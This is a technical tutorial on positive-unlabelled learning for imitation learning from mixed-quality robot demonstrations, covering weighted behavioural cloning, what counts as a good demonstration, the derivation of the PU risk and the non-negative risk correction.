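# Learning from noisy demonstrations with a small trusted set: positive-unlabelled methods and how they fail

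## Imitating a mixed pool of demonstrations with only a few trusted examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm, a hand-written control script, or another program that has already learned the task. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls all of them "the expert" and requires them to be proficient. Real collections of recordings often don't meet that requirement. They contain a few examples that someone has checked and many more that nobody has.

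Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is a family of methods for this kind of data. It trains a two-class classifier from examples of one class (here, the checked recordings) and an unlabelled mixture of both classes (here, the rest), and needs no examples labelled as bad. An imitation learner can then use the classifier's output to decide which unchecked recordings to copy.

### States, actions, policies

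At each time step, the learner observes a state, s, which for a robot might be its joint angles or the pixels from a camera, and picks an action, a, such as a torque for each motor. It picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In current work, a neural network usually computes this probability. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that a learner can copy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a person who steers an agent around obstacles with a keyboard while the computer records each state and the action the person chose.

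A policy's performance is measured separately. Benchmark tasks give a numerical reward at each step, and the return is the total reward a policy collects over an episode, though many papers use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight. The imitation learner never sees the reward. Experimenters use it to grade the finished policy, so papers in this field mostly report returns, often rescaled.

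### Where the mixture comes from

In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) give the learner a small trusted set of expert demonstrations and a large pool of demonstrations from one or more other sources. The pool may be much worse than the trusted set, though some of it may be just as good. The learner cannot ask the expert for more demonstrations or interact with the environment. This split is still a common starting point. For example, *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) assumes separate expert and general datasets by default, drops that assumption only in an additional experiment, and uses the method of Xu and colleagues as one of its baselines.

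Mixed pools of demonstrations accumulate with little effort. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) list human teleoperation (a person driving the robot by remote control), scripted policies and other agents that have run on the same robot as sources. Deployed robots add more data. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) describe robots that work on their own while a human teacher watches and occasionally takes over. This produces a few human corrections and a lot of uncorrected autonomous behaviour.

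Operators of unequal skill also produce a mixture, even when all of them are trying to do the task well. One dataset in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) contains demonstrations from 15 non-expert users, with 300 for each of two simulated tasks, picking up a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The recordings are long and show a lot of trial and error. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point to driving data from electric vehicles, where the drivers' skill varies widely and nobody has measured it.

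Bad examples go unlabelled mainly because a competent person would have to watch the recordings to label them. It is also hard to label a whole recording as bad, because it can mix expert behaviour with mistakes. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of professional basketball teams, which play at a very high level and still commit about 14 turnovers a game. Li and colleagues point out that a robot's action may be poor even if the teacher didn't intervene, and even if the attempt succeeded. Good examples are easier to get, because a team can ask one skilled operator to record a few on purpose.

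### Cloning a few demonstrations or cloning them all

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It treats them as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

L(π) = mean of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the policy gives it probability 0.01. Minimising the loss therefore raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, good or bad. If 100 recordings pass through the same state, 70 with a clumsy grip and 30 with a sound one, the policy with the lowest loss uses the clumsy grip 70 per cent of the time in that state.

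A small change makes the method selective. Multiply each pair's loss by a weight f(s, a) between 0 and 1:

L(π) = mean of f(s, a) · (−log π(a|s)).

If every clumsy grip has weight 0.1 and every sound one has weight 1, the 70 clumsy recordings count as 7. The best policy then uses the clumsy grip 7 times in 37, or about 19 per cent of the time. Setting f to 1 everywhere is the same as plain cloning of all the data, while setting it to 1 on the trusted set and 0 on the pool clones only the trusted set.

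Those two settings need no judgement about individual examples, and both can go badly wrong. The trusted set alone may cover too few states. A learned policy never reproduces its demonstrator exactly, and each small deviation takes it into a state slightly unlike those in the recordings. There it has less to go on and makes more errors, which take it further away still. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, because of these compounding errors, behavioural cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. Cloning the pool covers more states but also copies the mistakes made in them.

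Xu and colleagues measured both on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. Their "exp-rand-90" test used 10 trajectories from an expert policy and 1,000 from a random policy. One expert trajectory became the trusted set, and the other nine went into the pool with the random ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, cloning the single trusted trajectory scored 24.2, and cloning all the data in the pool scored 2.3. These are averages over five training runs, and the single-trajectory score varied a good deal between runs. In an easier version of the test with seven trusted trajectories, cloning those alone scored 74.8, so the nine expert trajectories hidden in the pool would have been well worth finding.

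The 2.3 is lower than it may look, given how much expert data the pool held. A randomly controlled Hopper falls over after about 22 steps, whereas the expert trajectories run for 1,000, so expert behaviour made up less than 1 per cent of the pool's trajectories but about 29 per cent of its steps. The large share of expert steps did not help, probably because almost all the random steps come right at the start of an episode. There the random trajectories outnumber the expert ones by more than a hundred to one, and a policy that falls in the first second never reaches the later states where the expert data would have been useful.

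Cloning the whole pool sometimes works better than cloning only the trusted set. On the same test with the Ant, a four-legged robot, Xu and colleagues got 11.1 from the trusted trajectory and 31.7 from the pool. Żołna and colleagues also got mixed results with a simulated robot arm. Cloning only the trusted demonstrations earned a higher return than cloning everything on a sliding task (181 against 103), but a lower one on a stacking task (129 against 210). Which choice works worse depends partly on how good the pool is, which the user does not know.

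### Scoring the pool

The alternative is to set the weights example by example, and for that the learner needs a scorer. A scorer is a classifier, usually another neural network, that takes a state-action pair or a whole trajectory and returns a score, d, between 0 and 1, as an estimate of how likely the example is to be good. Papers usually call it a discriminator. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, and here the learner has labelled examples of only one. The tempting shortcut is to let the pool play the part of the bad class and minimise

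mean of −log d(s, a) over the trusted set + mean of −log(1 − d(s, a)) over the pool.

The first term shrinks as the scores of trusted pairs rise towards 1. The second shrinks as the scores of all pairs in the pool fall towards 0. The pool includes the 9,000 expert steps in the Hopper example, so the loss penalises high scores for those steps too.

Raising the score of one pair tends to raise the scores of its neighbours, so the trusted examples partly protect similar pairs in the pool from low scores. But robot states are continuous, so two recorded pairs almost never coincide exactly, and a large enough network can satisfy both terms of the loss by memorising which set each pair came from. Xu and colleagues describe the end point, where everything in the trusted set scores 1 and everything in the pool scores 0. Weighted cloning with those scores is the same as cloning the trusted set alone.

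Żołna and colleagues use the term false negatives for good examples in the pool that receive low scores. To test the extreme case, they gave every state in the trusted set a reward of 1 and every state in the pool a reward of 0, then trained a policy on the recordings to maximise this reward. On the sliding task the policy's return was 58, far below the 181 from ignoring the pool. But on the stacking task the same labelling gave 208, about what cloning everything had given. PU learning keeps the same two files but changes the scorer's loss to allow for the good behaviour in the pool.

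The scorer comes from adversarial imitation, introduced by Ho and Ermon, in which the second class is the learner's own behaviour. The policy runs in the environment to produce fresh trajectories, and the scorer trains to separate these from the expert's. The policy then receives a reward that rises with the score d of each pair it produces, commonly −log(1 − d), and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The two steps alternate until, ideally, the scorer can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. This takes a great many trial runs, which a learner that has only two files of recordings cannot make. The method also imitates whatever the demonstrations contain, so, as Wu and colleagues note, flawed demonstrations lead to a flawed policy.

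### Other kinds of label

Several related methods also learn from imperfect demonstrations but need different information. Wu and colleagues use confidence ratings, which give part of the data an estimated probability of being optimal. This gives the learner direct evidence about bad behaviour as well as good, and the raters need to recognise good play but not produce it. Other methods use demonstrations ranked from worst to best. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) fit a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories. A policy trained on that reward can outperform the best demonstration in the set.

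Pan and colleagues' method needs almost no trusted examples. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration, infers each demonstrator's skill from the differences between them, and uses a few expert queries to determine which of the two inferred classes is the good one. One-class classification, by contrast, learns the boundary of the good class from good examples alone and doesn't use the pool.

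## What the label "good" refers to

PU learning takes the labels on the trusted set as given, so someone has to decide which recordings belong there. Papers in this field use four criteria: who produced the recording, whether it completed the task, how much reward it collected, and how smoothly the robot moved. In the Hopper test of Xu and colleagues, the choice of criterion hardly matters, because a random policy does worse than the expert on all four. In a pool of human recordings, the same trajectory can be good by one criterion and bad by another. The choice also determines what counts as bad, because a PU learner defines bad only as whatever is not good.

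### Four meanings

*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) defines a positive example as data collected by one target expert and a negative example as any other data. Negative examples therefore include random noise and data from clumsy operators and all other experts, however skilled. This definition suits the paper's method, PUBC, which filters the pool down to one expert's trajectories and clones those.

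In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) count an attempt as good if it completes the task, whoever made it. They work on adversarial imitation and object to treating all the learner's own attempts as bad. They argue that the aim is usually to complete the task, not to resemble the expert. Under this definition, a second expert's recordings are good, but so is a clumsy attempt that happened to finish, while an attempt that went well until it failed in the last second is bad.

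Labelling by return requires a reward, which the imitation learner lacks but the person preparing the data may have. For recordings from a contest in which three-fingered robots push and lift a cube, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues put the 0.4 per cent of episodes with the highest returns in the trusted set, assuming that the target expert had produced them. If "good" is instead defined as high return, someone has to choose a cut-off, and every episode below it counts as bad. Return also depends partly on luck, because the cube and its target start in random positions. A mediocre policy with an easy start may outscore a skilled one with a hard start.

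The fourth meaning comes from work on remote-controlled robots, whose recordings contain tremor and tracking glitches. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Dexora*, count an episode as good if its acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are low and the robot can replay it, completing the task without a collision. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* uses only smoothness, computed from the motion's power spectral density, which measures how much of the movement is rapid oscillation. Under these definitions, bad means jerky or hard to repeat, which may include a skilled operator's quick correction.

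However, a demonstration that makes a mistake smoothly still passes as good. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scorers that use only the actions miss the structural defects that damage policies. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) explains that these defects are worse than shakiness because random jitter around the right action averages out as the dataset grows, while a wrong action that recurs in one region of states does not.

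### Two experts with different habits

Suppose two equally skilled experts each produced half of the pool, each with their own way of doing the task. Nearly all of the demonstrations are good if "good" means successful or high in return, but half are bad if it means "from the target expert".

Wang, McCarthy and colleagues simulated this case for the Ant and a Humanoid robot. For each robot, they trained two expert policies with the same algorithm but different random seeds, and recorded 500,000 steps from each. The mean returns were close, at 3,034 and 2,910 for the Ant and 5,725 and 5,330 for the Humanoid. The trusted set held 2,000 steps from one of the two policies.

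The argument for discarding the other expert is about averaging. Say the robot has to get round an obstacle. One expert always steers left, which we can write as −1, and the other always steers right, +1. A policy that outputs a single number and trains on squared error looks for the action a that minimises

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)².

The answer is a = 0, straight into the obstacle, which neither expert would ever do. With only one expert's data the problem disappears.

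The measurements partly support this. On a normalised scale, cloning a single expert scored 0.84 on the Ant and 0.87 on the Humanoid, while cloning the two-expert mixture scored 0.73 and 0.69. Filtering the mixture down to the target expert raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.85. But a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent history and a target return, scored 0.84 and 0.88 on the unfiltered mixture. The comparison isn't quite fair because the Decision Transformer also receives rewards, but it suggests that the second expert's data does harm mainly when the policy can choose only one action per state.

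Diffusion policies are another way to avoid the averaging problem. They generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, so they can produce left or right instead of averaging the two. According to *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), this is often too slow for controlling a humanoid robot in real time. A policy that can represent both styles also doesn't always learn both. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) points out that a typical dataset pairs each exact observation with only one style, and a policy that memorises those pairs will show little variety.

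Dropping the second expert discards half of the competent data, including any states only that expert visited. It also leaves the policy with one way of doing the task. The same paper on diffusion policies lists situations where that hurts: when a search procedure picks the best of several candidate actions, when reinforcement learning later refines the policy by trying its alternatives, and when a constraint at run time rules out a planner's usual approach.

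Only some differences between experts are worth keeping. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, distinguish differences in path from those in speed. Two operators who move a gripper along the same path at different speeds produce different action sequences from the same starting view, which makes learning harder without adding new information. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict the usual speed for each view, then rescaled every demonstration towards that speed without changing its path. The average score on four real-robot tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, with every expert still in the data. The method would not suit a task like table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

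A filter can also accept two styles as good. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle and 20 with errors. Their filter, which detects inconsistency with the majority, picked out the 20 faulty ones. Other representations of the same recordings put the two valid styles in separate clusters, as they did the faulty demonstrations. The problem is harder for a PU scorer whose trusted set contains only lifts by the left handle, because its labels don't distinguish a lift by the right handle from a mistake.

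### Pairs, clips and whole trajectories

A label also applies to a particular unit, which can be a single state-action pair, a clip of a few steps or seconds, or a whole trajectory. Whole trajectories are easier to label accurately because averaging scores over many steps reduces noise. Suppose a scorer gives the target expert's pairs 0.6 on average and everyone else's 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off at 0.55 mislabels about 43 per cent of single pairs. The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the same cut-off mislabels about 5 per cent of 100-step trajectories. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring steps are similar and their errors tend to be correlated.

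Labelling whole trajectories instead of individual pairs can make a large difference to accuracy. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues average the scores over each trajectory and give all its pairs the same label. On the two-expert Humanoid data, this was 99.7 per cent accurate, against 89.3 per cent when they labelled each pair separately. On recordings of a real robot pushing a cube, the figures were 100 and 77.8 per cent.

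The averaging relies on a stated assumption that the policy collecting the data typically doesn't change within a trajectory. The assumption holds in simulated benchmarks, where one program runs from start to finish. It fails when a human takes over from a robot partway through, as in the recordings of Li and colleagues, and, in a looser sense, whenever an operator gets tired or loses concentration.

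When a good trajectory contains one slip, labelling the whole trajectory means either keeping the slip or discarding all the good behaviour around it. Labelling each pair could remove only the slip, but it relies on the noisy score of a single step. Labelling clips discards a little good behaviour on either side of the slip, but it allows the score to be averaged over a few more steps.

Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee (2026) show in *LOPAL* how much a single label for a whole trajectory can hide. They recorded 15 demonstrations of driving a simulated car round a track by keyboard, with a penalty whenever the car's centre left the road. The car left the road at some point in all 15, so a method that sorts demonstrations into successes and failures had only failures to learn from. Because that method learns to avoid the behaviour in failed demonstrations, it produced more penalties than the demonstrations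 did.

LOPAL gives each step a quality value, equal to 1 minus the average penalty in a short window around that step. A statistical model then learns how position, progress along the route and local quality are related. To generate a motion, the method uses the model to find the position associated with high quality at each stage, so the car follows whichever driver took that bend best. Both this method and simply deleting the penalised steps produced significantly fewer penalties than the same kind of model without the quality values. When a real robot arm traced a pipe with a probe, local quality information improved performance by up to 27.31 per cent on average.

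LOPAL measures its penalties directly, from the car's position or from loss of contact with the pipe, whereas a PU learner has to infer quality from a scorer. The LOPAL experiments therefore show how much accurate local labels help, but not whether a scorer trained on a few good examples could supply them.

How much a slip matters also depends on where it happens. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, call a state critical if a small change to the expert's action there can make failure much more likely. They train an adversary to find the most damaging small change, and define the criticality of a state s as

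C(s) = max over small δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where a is the expert's action and Q is a learned value that rises with the risk of failure. When a robot stacks cubes, criticality peaks as the gripper lines up with the cube just before the grasp, a moment that looks uneventful. An error of the same size earlier, while the arm is reaching, is often recoverable.

If "good" means successful, filtering by trajectory label discards the good opening of a failed trajectory along with the rest. Labelling clips instead can keep the opening. Sojib and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in an open drawer and close the drawer. They had 40 careful demonstrations and 20 containing common user mistakes. Dropping whole trajectories that their filter flagged gave a policy that completed the full task 45 per cent of the time. Dropping only the flagged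 subtasks raised this to 70 per cent.

In the same experiment, training on exactly the 40 careful demonstrations also dropped whole bad trajectories, but its success rate was 15 per cent, no better than training on all 60. Each rate comes from 20 or 40 attempts, so chance may account for part of the differences. Across four simulated tasks, saving the good subtasks made little difference on average (0.73 against 0.71).

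**A skilled recovery from a state that experts never enter** is a hard case for all three units. A trajectory label covers both the recovery and the mistake before it. A pair or clip label can separate them, but expert recordings contain no such states, so a scorer trained on them may score the recovery low because it is unfamiliar. In a coffee-making task described by Sojib and colleagues, the robot nudges a fallen coffee pod upright. Their measure of deviation from normal behaviour peaks as this repair begins, then falls over the next 200 steps as the task gets back on course.

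One remedy is to judge an action by where it leads. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) trains a scorer on states alone, uses it to find expert-like states in the pool, and keeps the few state-action pairs leading up to each one. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) likewise works backwards from expert states through poor trajectories to find routes to those states. Under this rule the nudge counts as good because it leads to an upright pod, which is where experts start.

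Recoveries may also be too rare to justify the effort. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics contest in which every team trained on the same fixed data. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.) The winning team had only about 100 trajectories from the final venue and dropped the longest and shortest 5 per cent. The long ones contained some recoveries, but far more of the hesitation and error that came before them. The team would have preferred to label short segments but had no time. The runner-up used a different model, filtered nothing and finished 1.9 points behind on a 100-point scale, so the contest gives little evidence of how much the trimming helped.

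### Good actions and useful ones

Even a perfect label for good behaviour would not determine what a learner should imitate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) finds that some demonstrations are more valuable than others even when all of them complete the task. It also reports that choosing training data by intuitive measures of quality is sometimes worse than choosing it at random. The method it describes, introduced in *CUPID* (2025), ranks demonstrations by their estimated influence on how well the trained policy performs when it runs on its own.

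An action that works well for an expert can be risky for an imitator. An expert can pass a cup within a millimetre of a shelf, but a policy that reproduces the motion with small errors will sometimes hit the shelf. A demonstration's usefulness also depends on what else the dataset contains. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) finds that more variety in the shapes of trajectories helps up to a point and then hurts. If every recording grasps a cup from the same side, one more such grasp adds almost nothing, while a clumsy but effective rescue of a tipped cup may be the only example the policy has of what to do in that state. A scorer that rates each example separately can't account for this, because it gives a grasp the same score however many copies the dataset already contains.

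## Training a classifier without labelled bad examples

Given a trusted set of good behaviour, the scorer still has to learn which behaviour is bad without any labelled bad examples. A simple count shows why this is possible. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 state-action pairs, of which 200 are good, and a scorer accepts 80 per cent of the trusted pairs. If the trusted pairs are typical of good pairs, it should also accept about 160 of the 200 good pairs in the pool. So if it accepts 160 pool pairs in total, almost none of them are bad, and if it accepts 400, about 240 are bad. This calculation requires knowing how many pairs in the pool are good, but not which ones.

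### Deriving the PU risk

The PU risk applies the same reasoning to a loss that a neural network can minimise. Let x stand for one state-action pair, though a clip or a whole trajectory would do as well. Write p(x) for the density of good behaviour (how often x turns up among good pairs), n(x) for the density of bad behaviour and u(x) for the density of the pool. If a fraction π₊ of the pool is good, then

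u(x) = π₊ p(x) + (1 − π₊) n(x).

With labelled examples of both classes, the scorer d would minimise the ordinary risk, meaning the expected loss:

R(d) = π₊ E_p[−log d(x)] + (1 − π₊) E_n[−log(1 − d(x))].

E_p is an average over good behaviour, and E_n an average over bad. The first term penalises low scores for good pairs and the second penalises high scores for bad ones. The learner can't compute the second term, because it has no sample of bad behaviour. But the mixture equation gives

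(1 − π₊) n(x) = u(x) − π₊ p(x).

Multiplying both sides by the loss −log(1 − d(x)) and adding up over all x turns this into

(1 − π₊) E_n[−log(1 − d)] = E_u[−log(1 − d)] − π₊ E_p[−log(1 − d)],

where E_u is an average over the pool. The right-hand side charges every pool pair as if it were bad, then refunds the charge on the good ones. Substituting it into the ordinary risk gives the PU risk:

R_PU(d) = η E_p[−log d] + E_u[−log(1 − d)] − η E_p[−log(1 − d)].

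The substitution relies on two assumptions. The first is that the assumed share η equals the true share π₊; otherwise the correction is the wrong size. The second is that the trusted pairs are a random sample of the good behaviour in the pool, because the learner estimates both averages over p from them. If they all come from one style of working, the correction leaves out the other styles.

The derivation also requires η to be the share of good examples in the pool used to train the scorer. Taking the trusted examples out of that pool can lower the share. If 20 of 100 recordings are good, moving 10 of those into the trusted set leaves 10 good recordings among 90, so the share drops from 20 to 11 per cent. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that using the old share with the depleted pool biases the PU risk in proportion to the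 drop. Setting η to the new share solves the problem. So does leaving a copy of the trusted recordings in the pool, since the formula doesn't require the two sets to be independent.

The formula took shape in two steps. In 2014 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wrote the counting argument as an equation for the error rate:

error rate = 2π₊ × (share of good pairs rejected) + (share of pool accepted) − π₊.

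For the scorer that accepts 160 pool pairs, this comes to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.04, or 40 mistakes per 1,000 pairs. These mistakes are the 40 good pairs it missed.

A network can't train directly on a count of mistakes, because a small change to its parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. It needs a smoother loss, but the equation relies on an example's loss as "good" and its loss as "bad" adding up to a constant, and some common losses don't have this property. One is the hinge loss, where the mismatch adds an unwanted penalty that grows with the true share. On nine pairs of handwritten digits with a true share of 0.9, du Plessis and colleagues got error rates of about 9.9 per cent with the hinge loss, roughly what a classifier gets by calling everything good. With a ramp loss, which has the property, they got between 1.4 and 8.9 per cent.

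The ramp loss is not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution even with a simple linear model. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, removes this difficulty by using one loss function for the trusted data and another for the pool. The PU risk above has this form, with a trusted pair contributing −log d + log(1 − d) and a pool pair contributing −log(1 − d).

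### The best possible scores

Suppose the scorer knew p and u exactly and could give every x any score it liked. The contribution of a single x to the PU risk is

−ηp log d − (u − ηp) log(1 − d).

This is the log loss for an example that is good with weight ηp and bad with weight u − ηp. If u is larger than ηp, setting the derivative to zero gives ηp/d = (u − ηp)/(1 − d), and so

d* = ηp/u.

When η equals the true share, ηp/u is the probability that a pool pair at x is good, and by the mixture equation it is at most 1. If η is too large, ηp can exceed u at some x, where the loss then falls without limit as the score approaches 1.

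The uncorrected loss treats the whole pool as bad, without subtracting the contribution of the good examples in it. At a single x, the loss is −ηp log d − u log(1 − d), which is minimised at d = ηp/(ηp + u).

We can compare the two on a pool with three kinds of pair. Only good demonstrators produce A, both good and bad ones produce B, and only bad ones produce C. The true share is 0.2, and η is set correctly.

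| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, p | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad behaviour, n | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pool, u = 0.2p + 0.8n | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Corrected score, ηp/u | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Uncorrected score, ηp/(ηp + u) | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0 |

The corrected scores equal the true proportions of good pairs in the pool, which are all of the A pairs and one in six of the B pairs. The uncorrected loss gives A a score of only 0.5, because the trusted A pairs pull the score up with weight 0.16 and the pool's A pairs, which are equally good, pull it down with the same weight.

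Both scores put A above B above C, and they always agree on the order because both rise with p/u. If r is the corrected score, the uncorrected one is r/(1 + r). The simplest shortcut, which gives the trusted set and the pool equal weight, also keeps this order, with scores of 0.83, 0.45 and 0. At the ideal optimum, then, the correction changes only the calibration of the scores, meaning how well they match real probabilities. Keeping the top-scoring 16 per cent of the pool would select all the A pairs with any of these losses. Keeping everything above 0.5 would select them with the corrected scores but select nothing with the uncorrected ones. In weighted cloning, an A counts six times as much as a B with the corrected scores and 3.5 times as much with the uncorrected ones.

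Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had already proved a closely related result. They considered a single collection in which each good example has the same chance c of being labelled. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples then estimates c times the probability that an example is good. Dividing by c gives that probability, though ranking examples doesn't require the division. In a demonstration, they drew 500 good and 1,000 bad points and labelled a fifth of the good ones. They estimated c as 0.193 from 20 labelled examples, and the rescaled classifier closely matched one trained on all the true labels wherever both classes were common. The factor is constant only if the labelled examples come from the same collection as the rest. With a separate trusted set, an uncorrected score g converts to g/(1 − g), which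 turns 0.143 back into 0.167.

### What goes wrong with finite data

A special loss may still be necessary, even though a one-line conversion can repair the uncorrected scores. The conversion only works on ideal scores, and a network trained on a finite sample may produce scores that are far from ideal.

In the A, B, C example, the uncorrected loss at its ideal optimum is about 0.34, and the A pairs account for about two thirds of it. The scorer can't reduce that part by measuring quality more accurately, because the trusted A pairs and the pool's A pairs are equally good. It can reduce it only by memorising which set each pair came from or by finding an irrelevant difference between the sets, such as a camera that moved between recording sessions. If it does either, its scores are no longer calibrated and no longer rank pairs by p/u.

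At the ideal optimum, where the network scores every A pair as 1, the correction from the trusted A pairs exactly cancels this penalty on the A pairs in the pool. However, the two terms come from different recordings, so they cancel only if the network scores those recordings alike. If it learns to tell them apart, it can avoid the penalty while the correction still lowers its loss.

Suppose a network has memorised its training data and scores every trusted pair 0.99 and every pool pair 0.01. With η = 0.2, its estimate of the bad-class term is

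−log(0.99) − 0.2 × (−log(0.01)) = 0.01 − 0.92 = −0.91.

The PU risk estimates an average of losses, none of which can be negative. Yet pushing the scores further, to 0.999 and 0.001, lowers the estimate to about −1.38, and each additional 9 in the first score and matching 0 in the second lowers it by another 0.46. Without a safeguard, the PU risk therefore rewards memorising even more than the uncorrected loss, which cannot fall below zero. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also warns that the estimate can fall far below zero.

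This is consistent with the guarantees in the statistical papers, which cover a more limited case. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) shows that for a fixed classifier the estimated PU risk is right on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₊ + 1/√n_u, where n₊ and n_u are the numbers of trusted and pool examples. A trained scorer isn't fixed in advance, because its parameters are adjusted to make the estimate as low as possible. With a flexible network, training will find parameters for which the estimate is badly wrong.

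Sample size also limits how accurate a classifier can be, whichever loss it is trained with. According to *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025), even an unlimited unlabelled pool can't make up for too few trusted examples, or the reverse. In the worst case, the number of each needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error allowed beyond the best achievable, so halving ε takes four times as many. These results apply to independent examples, so a trusted trajectory of 1,000 similar steps counts as far fewer than 1,000 examples.

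### The non-negative correction

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, put a floor under the bad-class term:

R_nn(d) = η E_p[−log d] + max{0, E_u[−log(1 − d)] − η E_p[−log(1 − d)]}.

For the network that has memorised its data, the −0.91 now counts as 0, and more extreme scores on the pool earn nothing.

A network trains on small batches, and the estimate from a single batch can fall below zero by chance. The algorithm therefore allows some slack, β. While the estimate stays above −β, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step on the whole PU risk. When the estimate falls below −β, it takes a step that raises the bad-class term, which partly undoes the memorising. A very large β switches the floor off. A second setting, γ, between 0 and 1, scales down the reverse step. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 throughout their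 experiments. Xu and Denil build the slack into the formula by replacing max{0, …} with max{−β, …}.

With η at 0.2 and trusted pairs scored 0.99, the correction subtracts 0.92 from the bad-class term. The average loss from treating the pool as bad must therefore be at least 0.92 to keep that term from going negative. The classifier can meet this requirement, for example, by scoring a fifth of the pool 0.99 and the rest close to 0. In effect, η sets roughly how much of the pool should look like the trusted set. The loss doesn't determine which fifth that is. Xu and Denil note that this depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning which examples its architecture and training lead it to treat as similar.

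Kiryo and colleagues first showed the effect on handwritten digits, with even digits as the good class. They trained a small neural network on 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without the floor, the training risk went negative. Its risk on new digits was at first lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but ended higher. With the floor, the network finished with the lowest risk of the three. A linear model gave identical results with and without the floor, because it wasn't flexible enough to memorise the data.

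They then trained deeper networks on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 labelled positive examples each. The version without the floor overfitted on all four, and the floor fixed this every time. It also beat ordinary classification on three of the four and roughly matched it on the other. That comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because the ordinary classifier had only about 250 to 560 labelled negatives, while the PU learner had the entire training set as its pool. The theory predicts an advantage for PU learning when

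π₊/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π₊)/√n₋,

where n₋ is the number of labelled negatives. In the first digit experiment the left side is about 0.054 and the right side 0.071. About 40 more labelled negatives would have reversed the inequality.

The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For a fixed scorer, Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. Suppose the true bad-class term is 0.05, η is 0.2, no single loss exceeds 1, and the pool is very large. With 1,000 independent trusted pairs, the chance that the estimate falls below zero is negligible. With 20, it could be as high as about 8 per cent, which limits the bias to roughly 0.016. Kiryo and colleagues also bound the error of a trained scorer, but that bound becomes meaningless for a network that can represent any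 function.

The floor doesn't rule out memorising either. A network that scores all its trusted pairs 1 and all its pool pairs 0 has a floored loss of zero, while the ideal scorer in the A, B, C example has a loss of about 0.11. The floor removes the reward for going below zero, and the reverse steps push the network back when it does.

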